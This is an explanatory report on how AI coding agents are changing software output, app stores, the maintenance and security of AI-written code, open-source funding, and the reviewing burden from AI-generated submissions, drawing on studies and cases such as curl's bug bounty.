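The increase is uneven across stores. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps on Google Play, the Android store, fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026, still half the earlier level. Google removes far more apps than the other stores, which makes its figures harder to interpret. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, but that growth began in 2024, before coding agents were widely available. The release of new programs did not speed up on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

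Public code has grown more consistently. Much of it is on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects. Malo, Yu and Qiu (*The Customer Is the Builder*, 2026) found that developers created 67 percent more public repositories (project folders) in the latest twelve months than in the twelve before. In September 2026, they found 16.46 million public commits (saved sets of changes) that credited an AI tool, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Copied projects can inflate this count, but it also leaves out work by the many people who use AI without crediting it.

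The timing suggests that agents mattered more than chatbots. Malo and colleagues also counted new packages, the reusable components that programmers publish for one another. On PyPI, the main site for Python packages, average yearly growth was 26 percent before ChatGPT, 1 percent from ChatGPT's release until early 2025, and 23 percent after the first coding agents arrived in February 2025. On crates.io, which serves the Rust language, growth over the same periods was 39, 19 and 123 percent. Someone using a chatbot still has to paste in the code it suggests, run it and fix it, while an agent can do much of that itself. Spam or changes to the sites' rules could also have affected the counts.

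### How many of the new apps AI built

Nobody has a direct count of AI-built apps. Apple credits "powerful AI development tools" with the surge in submissions. 9to5Mac quotes The Information's judgement that most new apps probably rely on AI, though the number is "difficult to determine". That is plausible, but relying on AI could mean anything from vibe-coding an app in an afternoon to a professional accepting a few suggestions.

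The number of apps built with AI can be higher than the number that exist because of AI. Suppose developers would have released 280,000 apps in the first half of 2026 without AI agents, as they did a year earlier. AI would then be responsible for only 280,000 of the 560,000 apps released, even if people had used it to build all of them. Some of the growth might also come from demand for apps with AI features, which developers would want to meet however they wrote the code.

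Many open-source projects contain a file of instructions for coding agents, which is a sign that developers used one. Malo and colleagues found 575 projects that appeared to offer the main functions of 12 commercial products, such as Photoshop and Notion. Of those created after February 2025, 47 percent had an instruction file, compared with 11 percent of the older ones. The file doesn't show how much of the code an agent wrote, and a project without one may still be mostly written by AI. The result shows that agent use is common among recent projects of this kind, but it can't be applied to app stores.

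### From written code to released software

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how much of the extra code became finished software. They compared three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as a developer types. Supervised agents edit files and run programs while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on an assignment alone and return finished changes for review.

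The researchers combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used its coding tools. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier, then compared the changes in their output. For example, if an adopter went from 10 commits a week to 25 (a 150 percent rise) while the matched developer went from 10 to 12 (a 20 percent rise), the estimated effect would be 130 percentage points. Taking the comparison from a year earlier reduces the risk that the matched developer was also using AI.

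The table shows the average effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A pull request is a proposal to merge finished changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version made available to users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
| Files changed | 50.8% | 187.0% | 52.4% | 290.2% |
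| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 148.3% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | – | 30.5% |

The last column gives the study's headline results, which round to 180 percent more commits, 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. These totals combine autocomplete figures from people who subscribed in 2022 with agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers produced them. The releases total includes nothing for autonomous agents, which couldn't publish releases themselves.

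#### How far to trust these estimates

Some developers may have adopted the tools because they were starting a busy project, which would have raised their commits anyway. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a tool for packaging software that doesn't use AI. Its adopters' commits also jumped, then settled at 23 percent above the comparison group's. Even if busy periods caused that entire difference, they would explain only about a fifth of the 109 percent effect for supervised agents.

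A randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced developers 19 percent slower. This conflicts less with the findings of Demirer and colleagues than it appears to, because the trial timed people using early-2025 tools on projects they knew well, while Demirer and colleagues counted output, which can grow because developers take on more work. The effect of agents also seems to depend on the model. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the effect rose sharply after a new model came out in November 2025, so the averages may understate what newer agents add.

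The estimate for releases is the least certain. Claude Code users had an estimated 29 percent more releases, but the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were 1.3 and 0.2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The calculation needed a starting level, so it left out everyone who had no releases in the weeks before adoption, including anyone who published a first program with AI's help. The study also excluded tools such as Replit and Lovable, which are mainly for people who don't program. Its 30 percent figure therefore describes established developers and is little evidence about the newcomers who prompted much of the talk about vibe coding.

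### Why much more code leads to few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of bottlenecks. Software passes through stages, and at each one a person has to combine the output of the previous stage with their own effort. For example, a developer has to check new code, fit it into the project, and decide whether the result is ready to publish. If AI doubles the amount of code but the developer has no more time to check it, much of the extra code stays unchecked.

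The model needs a number for how well extra material can make up for missing effort, called the elasticity of substitution and written σ. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, plenty of one can largely replace the other. For a single stage, the growth in output is:

growth factor = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which the incoming material grows, so A = 2 when the code doubles. θ measures how strongly the stage's output responds to that material, and 1 − θ measures how strongly it responds to human effort.

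The researchers estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. As an illustration, if code and effort have equal weight, θ is 0.5. Doubling the code then multiplies output by (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21, so output rises by about 21 percent. As the amount of code grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and the multiplier approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so even unlimited code would raise output by only about 26 percent.

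The best fit to the autocomplete results had θ at about 0.75 rather than equal weights. At that value, twice the code gives 43 percent more output, and unlimited code gives at most 59 percent more. That gain is only at the first stage after code-writing, and four more stages follow before the code becomes a release. Applying the formula repeatedly with the fitted values gives the following results.

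| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Model's prediction | Model's limit with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

In this model, autocomplete has already produced almost all the extra releases that faster code-writing alone could bring. The 20 percent gain from supervised agents is about twice the model's limit, so they must also help with later stages, for example by explaining changes to reviewers. Autonomous agents go further by writing the pull requests themselves. The limit applies only while people do all the later work, and it rises as agents take over more of it.

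The formula fits the data well, but the researchers fitted two parameters to five measurements and assumed that every stage works the same way. They call the result suggestive. The formula also assumes that human effort stays fixed. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more on testing and review, which would make the true gain larger than the formula predicts.

### How many new apps find users

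To measure use, Demirer and colleagues grouped apps by the month they first appeared and followed each group for three months. They counted installations on Google Play, users of Chrome extensions, and ratings on the App Store, where Apple doesn't publish downloads for individual apps. Their summary refers to four marketplaces, but the detailed results on use cover only these three.

Total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them. On the App Store and Google Play, it was roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024. For Chrome extensions it fell quickly, but it was already falling before agents arrived. Where the number of new apps rises but their total use doesn't, the average new app has a smaller audience.

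The share of apps with very little use also grew during 2025. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent. The share of Google Play apps with fewer than 100 downloads rose by less.

Nearly four in five new App Store apps were therefore already below the threshold before agents could have had much effect. The 86 percent also isn't the share of apps that nobody uses. Most people who use an app never rate it, so an app that a hundred people open every day could easily have fewer than ten ratings.

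The researchers considered whether the extra apps might help people without raising total use, by giving each person something that suits them better. They concluded that the growing share of apps with tiny audiences rules this out. That seems too strong, because the number of apps that find an audience can rise while their share falls. About 21 of every 100 new App Store apps in early 2025 reached ten ratings. A year later, there were 184 new apps for every 100 released in early 2025. If 14 percent of those reached ten ratings, the number would have risen from 21 to about 26. More apps would then have found a modest audience, with fewer users each on average, as might happen if people were finding apps that suit them better.

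#### Figures for the whole store

More recent data on use cover the App Store as a whole. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) cites Sensor Tower's finding that downloads rose only 2 percent in the first half of the year, while the number of new apps doubled. Most downloads probably go to established apps, so the total can't show exactly how new apps did, but it makes a boom in their downloads unlikely. For example, if new apps had supplied 5 percent of downloads in 2025 and their downloads had then doubled along with their number, the total would have risen 5 percent even if nothing else had grown.

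Apple's figures for 2025 are more favourable. First-time downloads averaged 930 million a week, 11 percent more than in 2024. The number of apps in the store also grew by 11 percent, so weekly downloads per app stayed at about 428. This average is a poor guide to a typical app, because a few very popular ones can account for most of the downloads. But the figures count against the idea that downloads stayed flat as the number of apps grew.

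### Poor quality or slow discovery

Demirer and colleagues suggest that use of new apps may be flat because the extra apps are worse or because people aren't finding them. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

Faster development gives good reason to expect lower quality. Most people used to spend months building an app only if they thought others would want it. Now that it can take a weekend, they can publish ideas they would once have abandoned, and they have less to lose by not improving them. TweakTown mentions copycats and malfunctioning apps among the new arrivals. Apple's rejection rate shows no sign of a collapse in standards, though, as it fell from 25 percent of submissions in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025. This is only weak evidence, because most submissions are updates and Apple may have changed how strictly it judges them.

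Slow discovery likely matters too, because people's attention doesn't double when the number of apps does. In an average week of 2025, about 164,000 of the App Store's 2.17 million apps, less than 8 percent, appeared in the top ten results of at least 1,000 searches. A new app with no ratings or reputation has to displace one that already has both. Over the year, about 1.37 million apps reached that level in at least one week, so new apps can get into the top results, but many may appear there only briefly.

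Apps released in late 2025 should catch up with earlier groups after a year or two if people are merely slow to find good apps, but should stay behind if the apps are poor. Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data from the period when agents were available, which is too little to tell which is happening. A store could find out sooner by showing a random selection of new apps to similar numbers of people and recording how many still use them a month later. If apps from 2026 kept as many users as those from 2023, discovery would be the main problem.

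### Software made for its maker

Some software has few users because its maker never wanted more, like the tool for tracking one person's houseplants. A football club's app for its 20 members would look like a failure by the measures above, even if it did what the club needed.

Much of this software never reaches a store and so can't explain why published apps have small audiences. But Burkhardt notes that the App Store is the only real way to distribute an iPhone app in most of the world, so a club that wants its app on members' phones may have to publish it to everyone. Such apps could account for some of the small audiences. 9to5Mac also describes vibe coding as most useful for hobbies and small projects. It is unknown how many published apps fit this description.

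There is better evidence for organisations. Malo and colleagues report on a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 nations. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. A company that bought 200 programs and skipped one would count, and the survey doesn't show how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked well. Still, it suggests that many organisations are using software that no app store would record.

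Building a program is attractive when someone needs only a small part of a commercial product. Malo and colleagues compare the full cost of buying with that of building, which includes checking, running and maintaining the program and dealing with failures. Suppose ten employees use a tool that costs $15 each a month, or $1,800 a year. A replacement might take $100 of AI use and ten hours of an employee's time at $60 an hour, for a total of $700. With one hour of upkeep a month, the first year would cost $1,420, saving the company $380. With three hours a month, upkeep alone would cost $2,160 a year, more than the subscription.

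This may be why national figures don't yet show a move from buying to building. In the United States, packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent of software investment between 2022 and 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. But the statistics value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same staff build twice as many tools with AI, the recorded investment doesn't change. The figures also end before most of the growth in 2026.

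The clearest public example of rapid building is the Craft suite, open-source programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. Malo and colleagues found that it grew to 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public work in autumn 2026. At least 61 percent of its commits credited AI. The suite drew problem reports or requests from 2,075 outsiders, and its files were downloaded over four million times. Those downloads include automatic updates, so they don't show how many people use the programs. In its own plans, the project described all 12 applications as unfinished and rated the typical one about half ready for real work.

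No comparable figures cover people who build software at home. Researchers could ask a random sample of adults whether they had made a program with AI and whether they still used it three months later. They should also ask what people used before, because a home-made budget tool that replaces a paid app reduces the measured use of software, while one that replaces a paper notebook adds use that app stores don't record.

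## Whether AI-built software is maintained

No study seems to compare how often owners abandon AI-built and hand-written apps of the same kind. The closest research follows agent-written code inside active open-source projects, where it lasts about as long as human code but may need more bug fixes. The best-documented harm comes from vibe-coded apps that leave private data open to anyone.

People often complain that nobody maintains AI-built apps. Abbe (2026), in *How AI is causing app litter everywhere*, describes tools that get a burst of attention and then break or disappear, sometimes because their makers don't understand the code well enough to fix it. Abbe gives no figures for this.

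### Abandoned, finished and disposable software

If nobody is fixing or updating a program, its owner may have abandoned it, but it may also be finished or meant to last only a week.

An app for a one-week festival needs no updates afterwards if the organisers take it offline and delete the visitors' details. If they leave it running, it becomes an abandoned app that still holds personal data.

A calculator that works offline and stores nothing can be finished. It might go five years without a change and still serve its users well. It becomes abandoned only if something breaks it, such as a new version of the phone's operating system, and nobody responds.

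Suppose the owner of a booking app that stores 50,000 customers' addresses adds features every week but never replaces a component with a known security hole. The app looks actively maintained, but its owner is neglecting the maintenance that matters most to the customers.

Researchers usually judge maintenance by recent commits, which would make the calculator seem abandoned and the booking app well maintained. *Beyond the Grave* (2026), a study of scientific software, cites earlier work showing that simple activity counts can misclassify projects in both directions. One study it cites counts a project as abandoned after a year without commits, while another, on JavaScript packages, sets the cut-off at two years. It would be more useful to know whether anyone would notice and fix a serious fault tomorrow, but outsiders can rarely tell.

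### How much software people abandoned before AI

Most public code never had an audience. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that of about 125 million GitHub repositories, only 10.32 million, or 8 percent, had ever received a star, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. There were 13.4 million JavaScript repositories, but only 392,828 projects had ever become a component of another.

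A project without stars isn't necessarily abandoned, so these figures are only indirect evidence. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) measured activity more directly in 27 specialised research tools. It counted a tool as inactive once it had gone 180 days without a commit. An estimated 29.8 percent were still active after four years, and 5.7 percent after seven. The sample is small, AI coding tools were available for part of the period, and an inactive tool may still work. Neither source covers app stores, where the rate of maintenance could be quite different.

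The baseline abandonment rate matters because a growing supply of apps produces more abandoned ones even if owners behave as before. Suppose owners abandon 70 percent of apps within four years, however they built them. They would abandon 196,000 of the roughly 280,000 apps that reached the App Store in the first half of 2025, and 392,000 of the 560,000 from the first half of 2026. A 70 percent abandonment rate among vibe-coded apps would then not show that their owners were more careless, but users would still face twice as many abandoned apps.

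### How long agent-written code lasts

GitClear, a firm that analyses programmers' work, reported that developers were rewriting or removing more code within two weeks of writing it as AI assistants spread. This raised the worry that AI code is disposable. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (*Will It Survive?*, 2026) tested this on 648,959 lines of code that 215 open-source projects had accepted from AI agents and people. They followed each line until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, and compared agent and human code within the same project.

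By the end of the study, developers had changed 28.0 percent of the agent-written lines and 34.5 percent of the human-written ones. These figures weight every pull request equally, so a few very large ones don't dominate. When every line was weighted equally instead, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. None of the study's main comparisons showed developers changing agent code sooner, which is good evidence that agent code isn't disposable, at least in projects like these.

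*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, July 2026) examined why developers changed code in 182 projects that regularly used agents, from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent-written and human-written code changed at similar overall rates, but developers changed agent-written lines to fix bugs at a 49 percent higher rate than human-written lines. A second statistical model gave 46 percent. The first model stops counting a line once someone changes it for another reason, while the second keeps it in the total as a line that will never need a bug fix.

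The true increase could be anywhere from about 5 to 112 percent in the first model, and the starting rate is low. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agent-written lines and 2.7 percent of human-written ones. Agent code also needed more maintenance in projects that accepted more changes without review. Review may catch faults early, but projects that skip it may also be less careful in other ways.

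In November, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried a similar analysis on their own data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. The result depended on how they identified bug fixes. When they searched commit messages for words such as "fix", agent code appeared to receive 32 percent less corrective work than human code. When they used language models to classify the commits, it appeared to receive 37 percent more. Neither difference was statistically significant.

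Keyword searches can mislabel commits because programmers also write "fix" when they are only tidying up. The language models matched human labels much more closely, and their result is nearer to that of Xia and Miller, whose classifier also matched human judgement very well on 100 commits. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that agent code needs more bug fixes.

None of these studies measures abandonment. Nobody changes the code of an abandoned project, so all of it would count as "surviving". *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones, but it couldn't rule out that people rarely used those files or found them hard to understand. The projects were also unusually well maintained, because Xia and Miller included only those with at least ten commits a month over the previous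 six months. This excludes an app that someone vibe-coded in a weekend and then abandoned.

### Whether agents make projects harder to maintain

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, January 2026) compared projects that had adopted coding agents with similar ones that hadn't. It estimated the effect of adoption from the difference in how much the two groups changed, as Demirer and colleagues did for individual developers.

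In 401 projects where AI agents were the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36 percent. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 18 percent, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 35 percent. In 117 projects that already used AI-equipped code editors, the increase in speed soon disappeared, but the complexity measure rose by 43 percent. The researchers adjusted for the amount of code, so the increase in complexity isn't simply due to larger projects.

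The second group's complexity was already unusually high two months before agents arrived, so agents can't explain all of it. Greater complexity also doesn't show that anyone has stopped maintaining the code. But if agents do make code more complex, future repairs will be harder, especially for an owner who has never read the code.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no evidence of a broad fall in quality after projects adopted AI. There was a short burst of activity followed by a decline, and a larger share of commits fixed bugs. However, the typical project had no reports labelled as bugs either before or after adoption, so counting those reports could easily miss a problem.

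Automated tests make maintenance easier because they show whether an update has broken anything. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) found tests in 52.8 percent of 335 vibe-coded repositories, compared with around 90 percent of popular projects. Popularity probably explains some of this gap, since developers have more reason to write tests for a project with thousands of users than for a hobby project, whether or not AI wrote the code.

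A fair comparison would use AI-built and hand-written apps of the same type, from the same month and with similar numbers of users. Researchers could then record how many owners in each group installed an important security fix within 90 days. This measure would avoid counting a finished app, such as a calculator, as abandoned just because it had no new features.

### What goes wrong for users

Many vibe-coded apps keep their data in a hosted database that the user's browser contacts directly. Access rules in the database should decide what each visitor can read or change. If the maker never sets those rules, the app still looks normal, but anyone who queries the database outside the app can get everyone's data.

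Wiz found an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder wrote none of its code by hand. The Chinese technology article *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that the database contained private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. Outsiders could also change the data, which would have let them take over any agent's account.

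Larger scans suggest that Moltbook wasn't an exception. wiwi reports that the Israeli security company RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files connected with AI and low-code tools. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3 percent, contained sensitive company information such as medical records and financial data. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) describes a later scan of 159,041 apps built with Lovable, a tool for people who don't program. The scan found that about 4,000 of them, or 2.5 percent, were leaking private data, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages.

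Security flaws are much more common than confirmed leaks. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) used AI agents to audit the code of vibe-coded apps and found at least one vulnerability in 91 percent of them. It rated about two-thirds of the 1,186 flaws it found as high or critical in severity. A thorough audit would find flaws in many hand-written apps too, so the 91 percent figure doesn't show how much AI added to the risk.

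Xia and Miller compared agent and human code and found that, per line changed, agents introduced serious security weaknesses 1.51 times as often as people did, and components with known serious vulnerabilities 1.15 times as often. An automatic scanner identified these problems, so some may be false alarms. The projects had experienced developers, so the figures may not apply to code written with agents by people who can't read it.

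Makers also leave passwords and access keys in code that anyone can download. IBM reports that the number of these secrets exposed in public GitHub commits rose 34 percent in 2025, the largest yearly increase on record. But public code was also growing quickly, so leaks per project may not have risen.

Most of these failures begin when someone publishes the app and become maintenance problems when nobody responds. A professional who receives a warning about an open database can usually secure it the same day. Someone who built an app by describing it to an AI may not understand the warning, and an owner who has abandoned the app may never read it.

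### Whether AI coding weakens the libraries it relies on

AI-built apps rely on open-source libraries, ready-made code that volunteers and small companies often maintain. Koren and colleagues argue that AI coding could reduce the supply of these libraries even as their use grows. Maintainers often earn money or reputation from people who visit their websites, read the instructions and ask questions. When an AI agent chooses and installs a library, the person using the agent may never visit the site or even know the library's name.

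In the researchers' economic model, developers pay to create a program before they know how good it will be, then decide whether it is worth the cost of sharing. AI makes programs cheaper to create, which encourages new projects, but it also reduces the income from sharing them. If *v* is the share of use that goes through AI, and maintainers earn only from direct users, the long-run result is:

shared packages after AI / shared packages before AI = 1 − v

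If 70 percent of use goes through AI, only 30 percent as many packages remain. AI also reduces the cost of development in this example, but only by about 12 percent. To keep as many developers starting projects as before, income per user must stay above this level:

minimum income / previous income = (1 − v)^0.1

If 70 percent of users use the software through AI (*v* = 0.7), maintainers could afford to lose about 11 percent of their income per user. They would lose 70 percent if they earned only from direct users. To keep the loss within 11 percent, they would have to earn at least 84 percent as much from each AI user as from each direct user.

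In the model, when only developers use AI and library users still visit the maintainers' sites, developers start more projects and average quality rises. The pessimistic result therefore depends on maintainers losing income, not on AI writing the code.

Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for designing web pages, is the clearest example. Its creator said in early 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent, even though the toolkit was more popular than ever. This fits the theory, but AI may also have hurt the company by generating designs that people would once have bought from it. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* gives further evidence from the same researchers' tests of six coding models. Packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers.

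The size of the predicted collapse is much less certain than its direction. The 70 percent figure is an illustration, and Koren and colleagues took their estimate of how easily one package replaces another from a study of video games. Many maintainers also have other income, such as wages or contracts with large companies. Koren and colleagues calculate that if AI users contributed nothing, such income would have to make up at least 84 percent of the total, and they say many projects fall well short.

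Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, replies that AI threatens only one way of funding open source, which depends on people visiting a project's website. Company donations, endowments and public money can still support maintainers. Whitacre, who is involved in two such funding projects, also points to OpenClaw, a vibe-coded project that became one of the most starred on GitHub within three months. Its popularity shows enthusiasm, but three months is too short to show whether people will maintain it.

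Despite their opposing titles, both sides have proposed that companies help fund software libraries. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with the libraries their models use, much as Spotify pays musicians. Whitacre once proposed a similar charge on cloud computing bills, but found in talks with companies that it would be hard to get them to agree. Until such payments exist, the libraries most at risk are probably those whose maintainers depend on selling something to visitors.

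### Whether AI makes maintenance cheaper

AI could also help maintainers do work they could never take on before. Whitacre cites Steve Faulkner of Cloudflare, who used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites, in a week.

Work at that speed leaves little time to read the code. If an agent converted a 500,000-line program to another language in ten days, it would convert 50,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read carefully. Such a rewrite depends on automatic tests and someone who knows how the program should behave, and the owner of a neglected vibe-coded app may have neither.

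Agents could also write mathematical proofs about a program and have a computer check them. Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, a proof covers every input within stated limits. For example, a proof might show that no input up to a certain size can make a library crash with a memory error.

Experts can take years to write proofs by hand that a software library behaves as specified. If agents made this work much easier, verifying one library could benefit every app that uses it. But a proof covers only the properties that someone chose to specify, so a verified library won't protect customers if an app that uses it leaves its database open.

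Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, is more doubtful about AI repairs. In *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, he says that writing code in the first place was never the main difficulty, and that AI tools are "much better at finding the problems" than at fixing them. Faulkner's rebuild suggests agents can do more than find problems when a skilled programmer is in charge, but it doesn't show how easy the new code will be to maintain.

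People still did most of the maintenance on agent-written code in 2025. Rahman and colleagues' November study found that people made 87.7 percent of the commits that changed this code. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines, but they counted lines instead of commits, continued until May 2026, and studied only projects that used agents regularly. Agents may have taken on more maintenance over that time, but the differences between the studies make it hard to tell.

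Faster maintenance should help owners who care about an app but lack time. If an agent cuts monthly upkeep from four hours to 20 minutes, a volunteer with a few hundred users might keep maintaining the app. Faster maintenance won't help if the owner has forgotten the app or doesn't know that anything is wrong. AI also makes new apps easier to build, so some owners will build a replacement and leave the old version online.

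The owners of the most neglected apps are therefore the least likely to use these tools. Hosting companies could instead have agents install security fixes, and could take dangerous apps offline if nobody responds to warnings. The agents would still need a way to check their repairs. *RepoRescue* (2026), which tests whether agents can get old projects running on modern systems, uses each project's existing tests to judge the result. Almost half of the vibe-coded repositories in the study of testing had no tests, so an agent would first have to work out what the app was supposed to do, perhaps with no owner to ask.

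## The cost of checking submissions and how platforms respond

AI has made bug reports, code changes and apps much easier to submit, but people still have to check many of them. Limits on who can submit, and how often, have eased the load on some reviewers, but the number of submissions has kept growing. Improving quality doesn't solve the problem either, because good submissions also take time to handle.

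### Why cheap submissions are expensive to receive

Suppose a software project receives 100 security reports a month and 20 of them are good. A reviewer then reads five reports to find each good one. If AI tools raise the total to 400 and all the extra reports are worthless, the reviewer has to read 20. A worthless report may take a minute to produce and half an hour to disprove.

If the extra reports are as good as the old ones, the ratio stays at five, but the total workload grows even more because someone has to fix every real fault. The figures in the table are based on half an hour to read each report and five hours to fix each fault.

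| Reports a month | Good reports | Read per good one | Hours reading | Hours fixing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 400 | 80 | 5 | 200 | 400 | 600 |

The project in the last row becomes much safer, but a job for one full-time maintainer has become a job for four.

When submissions take little effort to produce, reviewers also learn less about the people who send them. Andrew Lamb works on Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) explains that opening a pull request used to take substantial effort, which was evidence that its author cared about the project. Lamb felt that such people deserved a proper review. Now a short prompt can produce an equally polished pull request, and its author may never read the reply.

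### What open-source maintainers receive

AI agents opened over 40 percent of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Many of those agents probably work for a project's own developers, so the figure doesn't show how many pull requests are unwanted.

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account submitted 12 in under three hours. Each pull request also triggers automatic tests, and on some days the tests took more than seven hours to start.

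*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" and "ai spam". Removing false matches by hand left 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026, but two projects accounted for 42 percent of the total.

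These figures are a minimum, because a maintainer can close a bad pull request without calling it slop. Maintainers accepted 11 of the 1,786. They closed half of the rest within about six and a half hours, which suggests that obvious slop takes little time to reject.

Plausible code can take much longer to check. Lamb often sees AI-generated code that works but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. In one case, several people sent DataFusion patches that each handled a new type of query but introduced bugs that produced wrong answers. The maintainers eventually stopped accepting these patches and began designing a general solution.

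Maintainers may have called some human-written work slop. Raskin and colleagues found 117 cases in which the maintainer's only stated reason was that the code looked AI-generated. The researchers write that most of the pull requests received no explanation, although their table lists only 439 without one. About 4 percent of contributors protested. The others may have accepted the judgement, but a discouraged beginner might also leave without arguing.

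### curl's bug bounty and the reports that followed

The project behind curl, a data-transfer program, used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. In 2025, worthless AI-written reports began to take up much of the maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't work well either, because anyone could open a new account the next day. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

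The slop then stopped, but in April Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Almost all involved AI, and 15 to 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, so the maintainers were reading six or seven reports for each vulnerability. More of the remaining reports than before identified ordinary bugs.

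Ending the payments may have discouraged people who sent reports in bulk, but in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better tools. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, which the end of curl's bounty can't explain.

By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure*. On one day that month it received 18, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026) in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. For each real flaw, the team has to confirm the claim, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. Stenberg was already working more than 50 hours a week, which had begun to worry his wife.

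The project refused all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) described the break as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relief within days and returned to work they had neglected. No emergency occurred, but Stenberg couldn't yet tell whether attackers had benefited. A month's pause is riskier if a researcher finds a serious vulnerability during it and has nowhere to report it.

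In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanner reported a serious flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl project had published only two other flaws of that severity since 2021. It shortened its release schedule by two weeks and fixed this one along with 21 lesser vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg assessed 45 of the scanner's findings. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The last was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

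These results leave little doubt that AI reports have become useful to curl, but its maintainers still can't keep up. Since October 26, they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg says more than 90 percent of recent submissions were below high severity. He accepts that attackers will also see these flaws earlier. He expects each report to take the same amount of work, but more people to share it.

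### Waiting for Apple

Apple checks every app before it enters the App Store. *App Store review times are being dragged down* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026) reports that several small and mid-sized game studios complained in October that approval times had gone from one or two days to as long as several weeks. One studio had five apps waiting for more than a week, all of which Google Play had approved within 24 hours. Another complained that Apple, apparently using automated checks, had rejected its games as copies because they shared common features with other games.

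Apple replied that it had handled an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, taking 1.5 days on average and 14 hours for minor updates. That is more than double the weekly average for 2025, which was about 175,000 based on Apple's total for the year. Burkhardt reported that Apple had raised its standards for new apps in June, but that evidently didn't stop the growth.

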